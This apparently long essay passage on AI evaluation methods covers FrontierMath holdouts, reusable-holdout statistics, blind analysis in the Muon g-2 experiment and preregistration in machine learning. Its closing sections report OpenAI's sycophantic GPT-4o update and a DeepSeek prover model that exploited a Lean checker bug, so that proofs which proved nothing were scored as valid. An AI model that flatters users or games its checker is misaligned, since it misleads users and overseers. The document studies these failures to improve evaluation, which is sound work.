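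On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems that were not held out than on those that were, which is the direction leakage would produce. Epoch AI found that neither of the model's two gaps was statistically significant, but those tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so a gap there would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Withholding only a few problems protects them well enough, but it gives a weak test of whether the others have leaked.

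All these scores come from the first version of FrontierMath, which contained many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

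Scores on the corrected test are close to the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that in Epoch's June results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% of Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

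These results address the concern about access better than the earlier splits did. OpenAI's access is exclusive, so Anthropic reached 88% without it and beat an OpenAI model of the time. A score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems now in Tier 4. If OpenAI's figure covers all 41, GPT-6 Astra missed at most one held-out problem, and familiarity with the problems that weren't held out can't explain much of its score. Epoch does not appear to have published a split for the corrected version, and a split would now add little information. A developer choosing between strong candidates would also learn little from a test that nearly all of them pass.

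### What the mathematicians decided

A program marks each FrontierMath answer. The model submits a short Python function that returns a number, a formula or some similar object, and receives one point if that object is correct and none otherwise. But people chose the questions, and they could only choose ones whose answers a program could check. They could ask for the value of a quantity, for example, but not for a proof or a useful new definition.

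Marking only the final answer also gives full credit for methods that the problem's author dislikes. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved, accepted the solutions as valid but noted that they used unintended numerical shortcuts. The number theorist Ken Ono thought well of another solution but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. None of these opinions changed a score, which is partly an advantage for anyone trying to keep human judgment out of selection. However, such opinions can still influence the next test. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, Hass suggested a harder version, which the model also solved.

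Human judgment had the most influence over the problems' difficulty. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that contributors earned $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem they wrote that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend in the spring of 2025 to finish the set, and found ten such problems. Epoch AI had asked participants to work together on versions that would resist the problem-solving strategies of current AI, and its judges awarded a prize based partly on how long they expected each problem to remain unsolved by AI.

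Choosing problems that a model has failed makes the model look worse than it is. Suppose that authors draft 100 problems, each of which o4-mini solves on half its attempts. They test the model once on each problem and keep the ones it fails, which would be about 50. The model's score on those is zero by construction, but on a second attempt it would solve about 25. That would look like a big improvement, even though the model hadn't changed. The selected problems also reflect what mathematicians in 2025 believed AI would find hard, and the weaknesses of one company's model.

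Epoch guarded the problems while contributors were writing them. The contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it. But these precautions do not limit the human judgment that goes into the problems.

Epoch made some decisions after seeing results. In November 2025 it raised the limit on how much text models could work with tenfold, because more and more of them were reaching it. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It could re-mark the existing answers to one, but had to retest models on the other, and retested only those that had scored above 10%. These changes seem reasonable, and Epoch published each with a new version number, which gives readers part of a selection ledger. But a developer could make the same kinds of change to help a candidate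 it favoured.

How a test is run can matter as much as its content. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath when prompted to use Python, while Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. Epoch thinks OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, or the difference may come from the problem sets, which had 180 problems in OpenAI's run and 290 in Epoch's. A preregistered automated metric therefore needs to specify the tools, time limit and number of attempts as well as the formula.

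Epoch's newer tests use problems that nobody has solved, so there are no solutions to hide. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. All its attempts, including the official run, cost over $220,000 in total. Epoch reported the further attempts separately and left the official score at 3%, as it should with a fixed metric.

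Marking this test takes less human judgment than marking the original, but choosing the problems takes at least as much. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked his favourites among those he considered significant and difficult, an approach Epoch calls "highly subjective". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set of unsolved problems, for which working mathematicians make proposals and an editorial board decides which are interesting enough. The protection lasts only until somebody publishes a solution, because later models may learn it from their training data. Epoch plans to correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training ended.

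### How a secret test wears out

A holdout can lose its value even if no developer sees a problem. Suppose a developer builds 100 candidates, each with an even chance of solving any given problem, and tests them all on 50 secret ones. The typical score is 25, but the best of the 100 will get about 34 by luck. If the developer keeps that candidate, its score overstates its ability by 18 percentage points. On 50 new problems, it would probably solve about 25.

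Correcting for this is fairly easy if the developer lists all the candidates in advance, because the number of test problems needed for accurate scores then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that it is much harder if each score influences what the developer builds next. If the developer sees exact scores, the number of problems needed can grow in proportion to the number of tests. The standard remedy is to use new problems for every test, but this is often impractical, so people reuse the old ones.

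Competitions run by the company Kaggle show the effect in practice. Entrants submit a predictive model, see its score on a hidden test set, and submit an improved one. When a competition closes, the organisers score the best entries on a second, unused hidden set. Dwork and colleagues report that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the first set, although the entrants never saw either set.

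Epoch AI had accumulated more than 120 runs on FrontierMath by October 2025, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Many were repeated runs of a finished model, which don't make the test less reliable unless the developer acts on the results. How much reliability the test loses depends on how many design choices the scores influenced. Outsiders can't count those choices, just as they couldn't count the versions that companies tested privately on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

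Replacing a worn-out holdout is expensive when experts have to write it. At $7,500 per problem, 50 new ones would cost $375,000 in rewards alone. A domain-restricted AI might avoid this expense, because in some subjects a program can generate as many new problems as developers want. Such a program generated AlphaGeometry's training theorems. It would be difficult to make sure that the generated problems test an ability anyone cares about, and doing so usually means asking people to choose among them.

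### The reusable holdout

Where new problems are scarce, developers can make a holdout last longer by releasing less information about it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer can use the training set freely, but only the algorithm has access to the holdout. Before testing begins, someone sets a threshold, say 4 percentage points, and a budget, say 20. Each test then works as follows:

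1. The developer submits a candidate, and the algorithm computes its average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. The algorithm compares the gap between the two scores with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the algorithm returns the training score. The developer could have computed this anyway, and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
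4. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout score with a little noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

For example, if a candidate scores 72% on the training set and 70% on the holdout, the algorithm reports 72% and deducts no units. A candidate that scores 81% on the training set and 70% on the holdout has probably overfitted the training set. The algorithm might then report 71%, and 19 units would remain.

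The noise prevents the developer from working out how individual holdout items affect the result. Without it, a developer could make a tiny change to a candidate, see whether the kind of answer changed, and gradually tune the candidate to particular items. The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one item in the data hardly alters the probability of any output. Dwork and colleagues proved that choices based only on the outputs of such an algorithm are unlikely to fit the peculiarities of the sample.

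The simplest private method adds noise to every score, and the number of tests it can support grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size. Thresholdout can support many more because only overfitting counts against its limit. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

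They tested the method on random data. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random variables and a label chosen at random with even odds, so no rule could predict the label correctly more than half the time on new data. The simulated analyst chose the variables that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the holdout, and predicted each label by a vote among them.

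With an ordinary holdout and 500 variables, the rule appeared to be 63% accurate on the holdout, but its accuracy on fresh data was still 50%. Each variable's accidental correlation with the holdout labels was only about 0.015, but the analyst had kept only the variables that agreed with the training set, so they all pushed the votes the same way. When the analyst had to go through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables had a weak but real connection with the label, the analyst still found a useful rule through Thresholdout.

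### Counting the bits

A second approach in the same paper limits the length of the record of everything the developer has learned from the holdout, and requires no noise. If that record fits into *k* bits, it has at most 2^*k* possible versions, so there are at most 2^*k* candidates that the developer could test next. If the probability of a misleading holdout score is at most β for any candidate fixed in advance, then it is at most 2^*k* × β for the candidate the developer actually tests.

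Take a holdout of 1,000 problems, and call a score misleading if it exceeds the candidate's true ability by 10 percentage points or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts β at about two in a billion. The bound then depends on what the developer has already learned:

| What the developer has seen | Possible records | Highest probability of a misleading score |
|---|---|---|
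| Nothing | 1 | 0.000000002 |
| 10 pass-or-fail results | 1,024 | 0.000002 |
| 20 pass-or-fail results | about 1 million | 0.002 |
| 30 pass-or-fail results | about 1 billion | no guarantee |
| 2 exact scores | about 1 million | 0.002 |
| 3 exact scores | about 1 billion | no guarantee |

An exact score out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, so revealing it weakens the guarantee almost as much as revealing ten pass-or-fail results. This is a precise reason to use a firewall that shows developers only whether a candidate passed.

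Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, SparseValidate, takes advantage of this. The developer may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a candidate's accuracy is at least 70%, and the algorithm answers truthfully. The record stays short if one answer is rare. A hundred results would normally take 100 bits, but if the algorithm stops once three candidates have failed, there are at most 166,751 possible records, which take only about 17 bits. With the holdout of 1,000 problems, the chance of a misleading score would still be below 0.04%. A team could therefore run a hundred tests if its candidates usually passed, but would soon have to stop if they often failed.

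By this standard, FrontierMath's holdouts are very small. For the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, even a margin of 20 percentage points gives a β of about 1.4%. One exact score raises this bound to 78%, and a second removes the guarantee. For the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, a single exact score is enough to remove it. The bound assumes the worst possible use of every bit, so losing the guarantee does not mean that anyone has overfitted to those problems. But after several published scores, confidence in the holdout has to come from what people know about the developer's conduct.

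### Good scores for the wrong reasons

The guarantees also assume that the holdout is a random sample from a larger population, and that people want to know how a candidate would do on the rest of that population. FrontierMath's problems are not a random sample of mathematics. At best they represent the problems that its contributors would write under the instructions they were given, so a reusable holdout can show only that a candidate's score would carry over to more problems of that kind.

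This matters for leakage. Suppose the mathematicians tend to choose problems with surprisingly neat answers. A system trained on their problems might learn to guess neat answers whenever it gets stuck, which is a crude human model. It would do well on the training problems, on the holdout, and on any new problems from the same mathematicians. Because the training and holdout scores would agree, Thresholdout would return the training score without using any of its budget. That would be correct, since the system would have learned a real tendency of the people who wrote the test rather than overfitted.

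The counting argument is more useful here than the guarantee about scores. If an evaluation sends developers only *k* bits, it can lead them to at most 2^*k* different systems, whatever standards it applies. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts from a panel of mathematicians could therefore lead to at most 1,024 different systems, even if the verdicts were entirely a matter of taste. But this limit covers only the information developers receive from the evaluation. Thresholdout does not restrict how often they consult the training set, and if the same people wrote both sets, their preferences can still influence the system through the training set. To detect the preference for neat answers, developers would need problems from a different source, such as a program that generates them without regard to how the answers look.

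## Muon g-2: sealing the result until the analysis is fixed

Withholding test problems stops developers from tuning a system to them, but people can also bias a result while they analyse it. Particle physicists guard against this by hiding the answer from themselves. In the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US national laboratory, researchers had all their data and could check almost everything about it, but for years at a time they could not work out the number they were measuring. The experiment is evidence about how to seal a result, but it did not involve developing an AI, so whether the method suits AI development needs separate testing.

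### What the physicists measured

A muon is a short-lived particle similar to the electron but heavier, and it behaves like a tiny bar magnet. Its magnetic strength depends on a number called g, which would be exactly 2 if nothing disturbed the muon. Other particles constantly appear and vanish around it, and they raise g by about a tenth of one percent. Physicists can calculate this excess from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. If a precise measurement disagreed with the calculation, undiscovered particles might be the cause.

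The Fermilab team sent muons round a magnetic ring about 14 metres across. A muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than the muon circles the ring, gaining a full turn about 229,000 times a second. When muons decay they emit positrons, and the number of high-energy positrons reaching the ring's 24 detectors rises and falls at this frequency. Dividing the frequency by the strength of the magnetic field, and multiplying by known constants, gives the muon's magnetic anomaly, (g − 2)/2.

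Cushman recounts in *Muon's Escalating Challenge to the Standard Model* that an earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had measured a value above the theoretical one, and that by 2020 the gap had grown to 3.7 standard deviations. The analysts knew both values, so a new result could look right to them by matching either.

### The secret clock

The detectors timed each positron with a clock that would normally tick 40 million times a second. In March 2018, two Fermilab scientists from outside the experiment set it to a different rate, which only they knew, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 million ticks a second. Anyone who assumed 40 million would get a frequency 25 to 75 parts per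 million too high, or roughly 6 to 17 hertz.

The disagreement with theory was much smaller. Figures in Wright's *Mismatch with Standard-Model Predictions Reaches 5 Sigma* put the 2023 measurement about 2 parts per million, or half a hertz, above the prediction. Analysts therefore couldn't tell from their own numbers whether they were confirming Brookhaven's result, the theory or neither.

The two scientists were Joe Lykken, then Fermilab's deputy director of research, and Greg Bock. Lykken told Gizmodo that the clock's readout sat behind a locked cabinet and that the settings for the first run were in two sealed envelopes. Later runs had new settings. A second hidden clock let the team confirm that the first kept steady time without learning its rate.

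The analysis teams also hid their results from one another. Khechadoorian explains in *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2* that each analyst chose a phrase, which a program turned into a further secret offset. Otherwise, a team might have kept adjusting its method until its result matched the others'.

A constant offset hides very little besides the result, because it changes every frequency by the same proportion. The analysts could still compare one detector with another, or high-energy positrons with low-energy ones, and look for patterns their model didn't explain. When one batch of data gave an unusual value, the team investigated the experimental conditions, and the next batch was normal. They kept the unusual batch, although including it moved the measured ratio by 24 parts per billion.

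### When analysts stop looking for errors

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the bias that this procedure prevents. Experimenters compare their result with accepted theory or earlier experiments. If it disagrees, they look for a bug, will probably find one, and keep finding and fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. They should instead stop when they believe they have dealt with all the substantial errors.

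Suppose the true value is 110 and everyone expects 100. The analysis has two bugs, one that adds 10 and another that subtracts 10, so the first result is 110. This looks wrong, so the analysts search, find the bug that adds 10, and fix it. The result is now 100, so they stop. The repair was correct, but it made their answer worse. If the result had been hidden, they would have had no reason to stop after the first bug.

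The same source cites two signs that this happens in practice. The accepted values of some particle properties have drifted far over time, but never by more than one standard deviation at a time. Some measurements from two electron-positron colliders also agreed with one another and with theory much better than their stated uncertainties implied. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces blind analysis in particle physics to a group's claim to have found free quarks. Luis Alvarez noticed that the claim depended on several corrections and on choices about which data to accept, and suggested a blind analysis. The group published no further results on free quarks.

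AI developers face a similar temptation whenever they debug a candidate because its output looks wrong. If the transit reviewers look for bugs only when a map seems strange to them, their expectations shape the system even if every repair is correct.

### Opening the envelopes

Before each unsealing, each team finished its analysis and had others review it. The teams then switched to a shared secret offset so that they could compare answers while the true value remained hidden. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the final round this comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses, and that fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion. The analysts looked for errors because some numbers disagreed, but they did not know which changes would bring them closer to the expected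 answer. They then froze every part of the calculation. According to Li's (2023) slides, *New Physics Potential from Muon g-2 Experiment at Fermilab*, the collaboration also had to vote unanimously to open the envelopes for the 2023 result.

The Muon g-2 physicists unsealed the result in Liverpool in July 2023. The first number drew gasps, according to Oman Observer's *Physicists Move Closer to a Theoretical Duel* (2023), but a final calculation then gave a value that matched the 2021 result. The analysis was already frozen, so nobody could change it in response to the first number.

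The final result, released in June 2025, put the anomaly at 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. This is like measuring the distance from New York to Chicago to within about 15 centimetres. In 2023 the measurement was about five standard deviations from the established prediction, but in 2025 theorists adopted a new calculation that agrees with the measurement. If analysts had kept looking for errors until their result matched the old prediction, they would have moved it away from the value that theory now supports.

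Sealing the answer did not prevent every mistake. While working on the final data, the team found three corrections to its earlier results, one of them for a sign error. Together they moved the 2021 result by 50 parts per billion and the 2023 result by 98, a little under half of the 2023 result's stated uncertainty. The team revised its answers openly, although Cushman had written that physicists can neither retract nor revise an answer once they unseal it. It settled the corrections before unsealing the new result, so it could not have chosen them to make old and new agree. The corrected 2023 value and the new one differed by only about 8 parts per billion. That agreement would have been much less convincing if the team had found the sign error after seeing a mismatch.

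### Reviewing plans at a machine-learning conference

Preregistration addresses the same bias by fixing the plan in advance, whether or not anyone hides the result. It is common in medicine and psychology but rare in machine learning. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 to try it. The organisers of the first workshop complained in *The pre-registration experiment* that the field rewards researchers for beating the best score so far. Negative results often go unreported, so other groups waste time repeating the same experiments.

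The workshops split publication into two phases. NeurIPS's *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021) first asked for a proposal of up to five pages that described an experiment but contained no results, so reviewers had to judge the reasoning and the design. If a proposal was accepted, its authors ran the experiments and wrote a full paper, with a recommended limit of four extra pages for the experiments.

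PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* collects the full papers from the first year, so at least some authors completed both phases. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers of the second workshop called the first a successful pilot, but they do not appear to have published how many accepted plans led to results papers, how often authors departed from their plans, or how burdensome authors found the process. The workshops therefore show that the process can work at a small scale, but not how often it works or whether it would be practical for a company under commercial pressure.

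*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports a small study in which six PhD students followed a preregistration protocol while planning a model to predict depression in teenagers. Five of the six saw clear value in the protocol, and in several cases it may have prevented a biased estimate of how well a model would perform on new data. The students also saw obstacles to wide adoption. Each took part in a one-to-one session on a problem the researchers supplied, which is much easier than keeping to a plan through months of development.

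### Preregistered AI studies in 2026

Several AI studies from 2026 published enough detail to show how their plans worked in practice. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) enforced its plan with software that started an experiment only if the plan on file was byte-for-byte identical to the version the researchers had committed. They planned to run each of 15 combinations once, but one kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, they wrote down that another failure would count as missing data, and when it failed, they recorded it that way.

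A planned seal failed in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026). The researchers intended to hide the outcomes of 60 training runs until all had finished, but their software evaluated each model as soon as it was ready, so they saw outcomes before correcting a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 and before reaching their verdict. They reported that nothing they saw led them to change the science, but some records that could have helped outsiders check this were missing. A seal is much safer when the people behind it lack the information needed to break it by accident. In the muon experiment, a premature look would have revealed only a shifted number, because the analysts never had the clock setting.

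Other departures came from problems the researchers had not foreseen. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, had planned to use only abstracts. Its researchers later added the full text of 4,766 papers but kept the abstracts as the basis for their main figures. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, had a sign error in one of its written predictions, and one planned analysis could not produce a usable estimate. The researchers also added an unplanned comparison and labelled it a diagnostic.

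All four studies departed from their plans in some way and disclosed it. Four studies are too few to give a typical rate, and these researchers were probably more conscientious than most. They also used preregistration to answer research questions, whereas a developer would use it to decide which version of a system to keep.

### Why AI development is harder to seal

The muon team announced only three results in six years of data collection and two more years of analysis, whereas an AI developer may want a score for every candidate, perhaps several times a week. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* notes that blind analysis usually takes longer. That delay matters more to a company whose competitors release new models every few months.

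The physicists could do nearly all their work without knowing the anomaly's value because their analysis choices did not need to depend on it. Developers, however, use scores to choose between candidates. Adding the same secret offset to every score would hide the true scores but not their ranking. For example, if three candidates had true scores of 60%, 64% and 71%, the third would still appear 7 points ahead of the second.

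| Candidate | True score | With one shared offset of +7 | With separate offsets of +9, −3 and −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| B | 64% | 71% | 61% |
| C | 71% | 78% | 63% |

With the shared offset, C still looks best and B second best, so developers can select as before. Separate offsets hide the ranking but still let developers compare a single candidate's scores across topics. They could see that C does worse on geometry than on algebra, and look for the reason, without knowing whether C beats A. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a blog post about blinding in psychology, points out that blinding needs at least two parties, one to blind the data and another to plan the analysis. Here, the first party could hold the offsets and pick the winner by a rule everyone had agreed on in advance.

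This would work only if developers couldn't see the candidates' answers to the test, since otherwise they could mark the answers themselves. They would also have to accept not knowing whether last month's work had helped, which many would find hard.

A fixed plan can also miss a candidate's failure if nobody thought to measure it. Physicists have an unwritten rule against changing anything after unsealing unless it would be stupid not to. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives the example of a search for dark matter in which every candidate event occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. The exception is sensible, but deciding when it applies requires the kind of judgment that the seal was meant to exclude.

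### Exploring first and confirming later

A common reply is that researchers can separate exploration from confirmation. They can check results and try new metrics as often as they like, then freeze everything and run one sealed test on fresh material. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that physicists may use early data to design an analysis, but must exclude those data from the final result to call it fully blind. If reviewers discover that a team tuned its analysis to maximise the result, the team must discard the data it used and obtain more. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue that blinding can even help exploration by exposing researchers to unexpected patterns that encourage creativity and scrutiny.

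The separation works well for physics partly because muons stay the same however people analyse them, whereas exploration in AI development changes the system itself. A sealed final test keeps the audit independent and can show whether the system is as good as its developers think, but it cannot remove information about people that entered the system through months of earlier repairs.

Developers could reduce that information by discarding every exploratory candidate and training a new one from a frozen recipe. If the recipe has 30 settings with ten options each, the developers' choices carry at most about 100 bits. Changes to the code and the training problems would also count, and could easily carry more. The developers would also have to pay for another full training run.

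Separating the stages also gives developers a way to handle surprises. If an AI trained only to design electronic circuits passes the sealed test, but an engineer notices that its designs work only at the simulator's default temperature, the developers can report the pass, refuse to use the system, and add a temperature test to the plan for the next one. They can reject a system because of an unplanned observation, but they should never approve one that failed the planned test because it did well on a measure they thought of afterwards. Each refusal still involves human judgment, so the developers should record it in the selection ledger.

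Repeated failure is a harder problem, because the muon team could publish whatever number came out, but a developer whose candidate fails will want to repair it and try again. Suppose every candidate is flawed and each has a 10% chance of passing the sealed test by luck. If the developers use a completely new test each time, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 41% with five candidates and 88% with 20. The developers therefore need to decide beforehand how many sealed runs they will allow. To keep the overall risk near 10% across five runs, they would need a test that flawed candidates pass only about 2% of the time, and such a test would usually be longer and more expensive.

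## GPT-4o in April 2025: when metrics outweighed testers' doubts

Developers can reject a system over a fault that no planned test covered, but only if someone notices the fault and has the authority to stop the release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers had doubts. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The incident is a well-documented case in which good scores conflicted with an informal warning. It does not test domain restriction, because GPT-4o is a general chatbot that learned from human writing and human ratings, or fixed metrics, because OpenAI did not preregister the ones it used to judge the update.

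### How OpenAI built and tested the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. They train this model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give answers that score highly on several reward signals. These signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

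The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Finally,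 Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and thought it felt off.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do harm with the model | Among the best of the candidates |
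| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users liked it |
| Vibe check | How the model felt to experienced testers | Slightly off |

None of the formal checks specifically measured sycophancy. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a specific objection rather than a vague unease.

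### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI decided to launch the model because trial users had liked it. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Complaints started right away. In an example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

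That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Measured performance had also helped get HH released.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it announced changes to its release process. OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. It would value hands-on testing more, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

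Most of these changes give people's opinions more influence over which model OpenAI releases. That makes sense for a chatbot, whose purpose is to deal with people. If the developers of a domain-restricted system made the same changes, they would widen the selection channel.

### Approval in the training and in the test

User approval influenced GPT-4o through both the inner and the outer loop. Ratings became a reward in training, and the A/B results helped OpenAI choose HH and decide to launch it. Choosing among a handful of versions gave the model far less information about users than training on their ratings could. But the A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to earn them through flattery would be likely to do well. The test was therefore no longer an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that reviewers of transit designs would lose their independence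 in the same way.

This is a good reason to keep approval out of both training and selection. But if OpenAI had fixed its existing metrics in advance and let nothing else decide, HH would have passed despite the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks, and a strict rule in favour of metrics would have required it to do so.

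A preregistered test for sycophancy with a sensible pass mark might well have stopped HH. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had already identified it as something ChatGPT should avoid. A defender of fixed metrics could fairly reply that, in this case, OpenAI merely lacked the right one. But developers can write metrics only for faults they have thought of, and they need informal inspection for the others.

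One correct warning doesn't show that testers are reliable. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica doubts that people's judgments of a model's personality are stable or very informative about an update's risk. But even an unreliable warning can be worth heeding. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw that the metrics miss, and testers object to 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 6 flawed ones and 18 sound ones. Three-quarters of their objections would be mistaken, but acting on all of them would still reduce total harm if a bad release did more than three times as much harm as a needless delay.

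OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out fine, so outsiders cannot estimate the real figures. A selection ledger would provide them if it recorded every objection, including those managers overruled.

### A theorem prover and its faulty checker

A system trained only on mathematics has no user to flatter, and a program can check its proofs. But if the checker has a fault, training can reward the system for exploiting it. This seems to have happened with a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in the same week as OpenAI's rollback.

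*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes two language models that write proofs in Lean, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They were not domain-restricted, since the larger was built on a general language model and helped train the smaller. In reinforcement learning, however, a proof earned 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 if not, so human opinion of the proof did not affect that reward. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an undergraduate competition, the larger model solved 49. The smaller appeared to solve 13 that the larger had not. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller model often used unusual commands concerning the sizes of sets, and presented this as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning.

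Lean's users soon found another explanation on their discussion forum. Wang Jingting, who had tried the smaller model and liked it, pointed out in Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) that both sample proofs used a command called "apply?" and seemed to prove nothing of substance. The command searches for a useful next step. If it finds none that completes the proof, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder and should print a warning. In the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, combining "apply?" with one of the unusual commands could suppress the warning and other error messages. Lean never added the theorem to its list of proven results, but DeepSeek's checker seems to have treated the absence of these messages as success.

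As with HH, the developers scored the model with the same kind of check that had rewarded it in training, and people who looked at the output saw what the check had missed. But inspection is much less useful when the inspectors are hoping for a good result. Ren and colleagues also looked at the output, and they mistook the trick for a skill.

The bug had little effect on the main results. DeepSeek had released 439 solutions to problems from another benchmark, miniF2F, and only one relied on the bug. George Tsoukalas, who was validating the PutnamBench results, ran the 49 proofs through a stricter checker, and all of them passed. He also compared them with the original problems and found that two of the formal statements contained errors that made them much easier to prove, which reduced the count to 47. DeepSeek later revised its paper to acknowledge that the smaller model had used the bug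 on several problems. *Prover Agent* (2025) reports new tests of a competing model, run as a precaution because bugs like this one can make a checker accept invalid proofs.

In a Lean Zulip (2025) discussion that December, the AI researcher Jason Rute described AI's exploitation of Lean's quirks as rare so far. In July 2026, however, a more serious fault came to light in Lean's kernel, the core program that makes the final check of whether a proof is valid. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers generated by a simple rule. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a kernel bug that they fixed an hour after receiving a report. The incident is evidence of a weakness in the checker, but it doesn't show that an AI decided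 to cheat.

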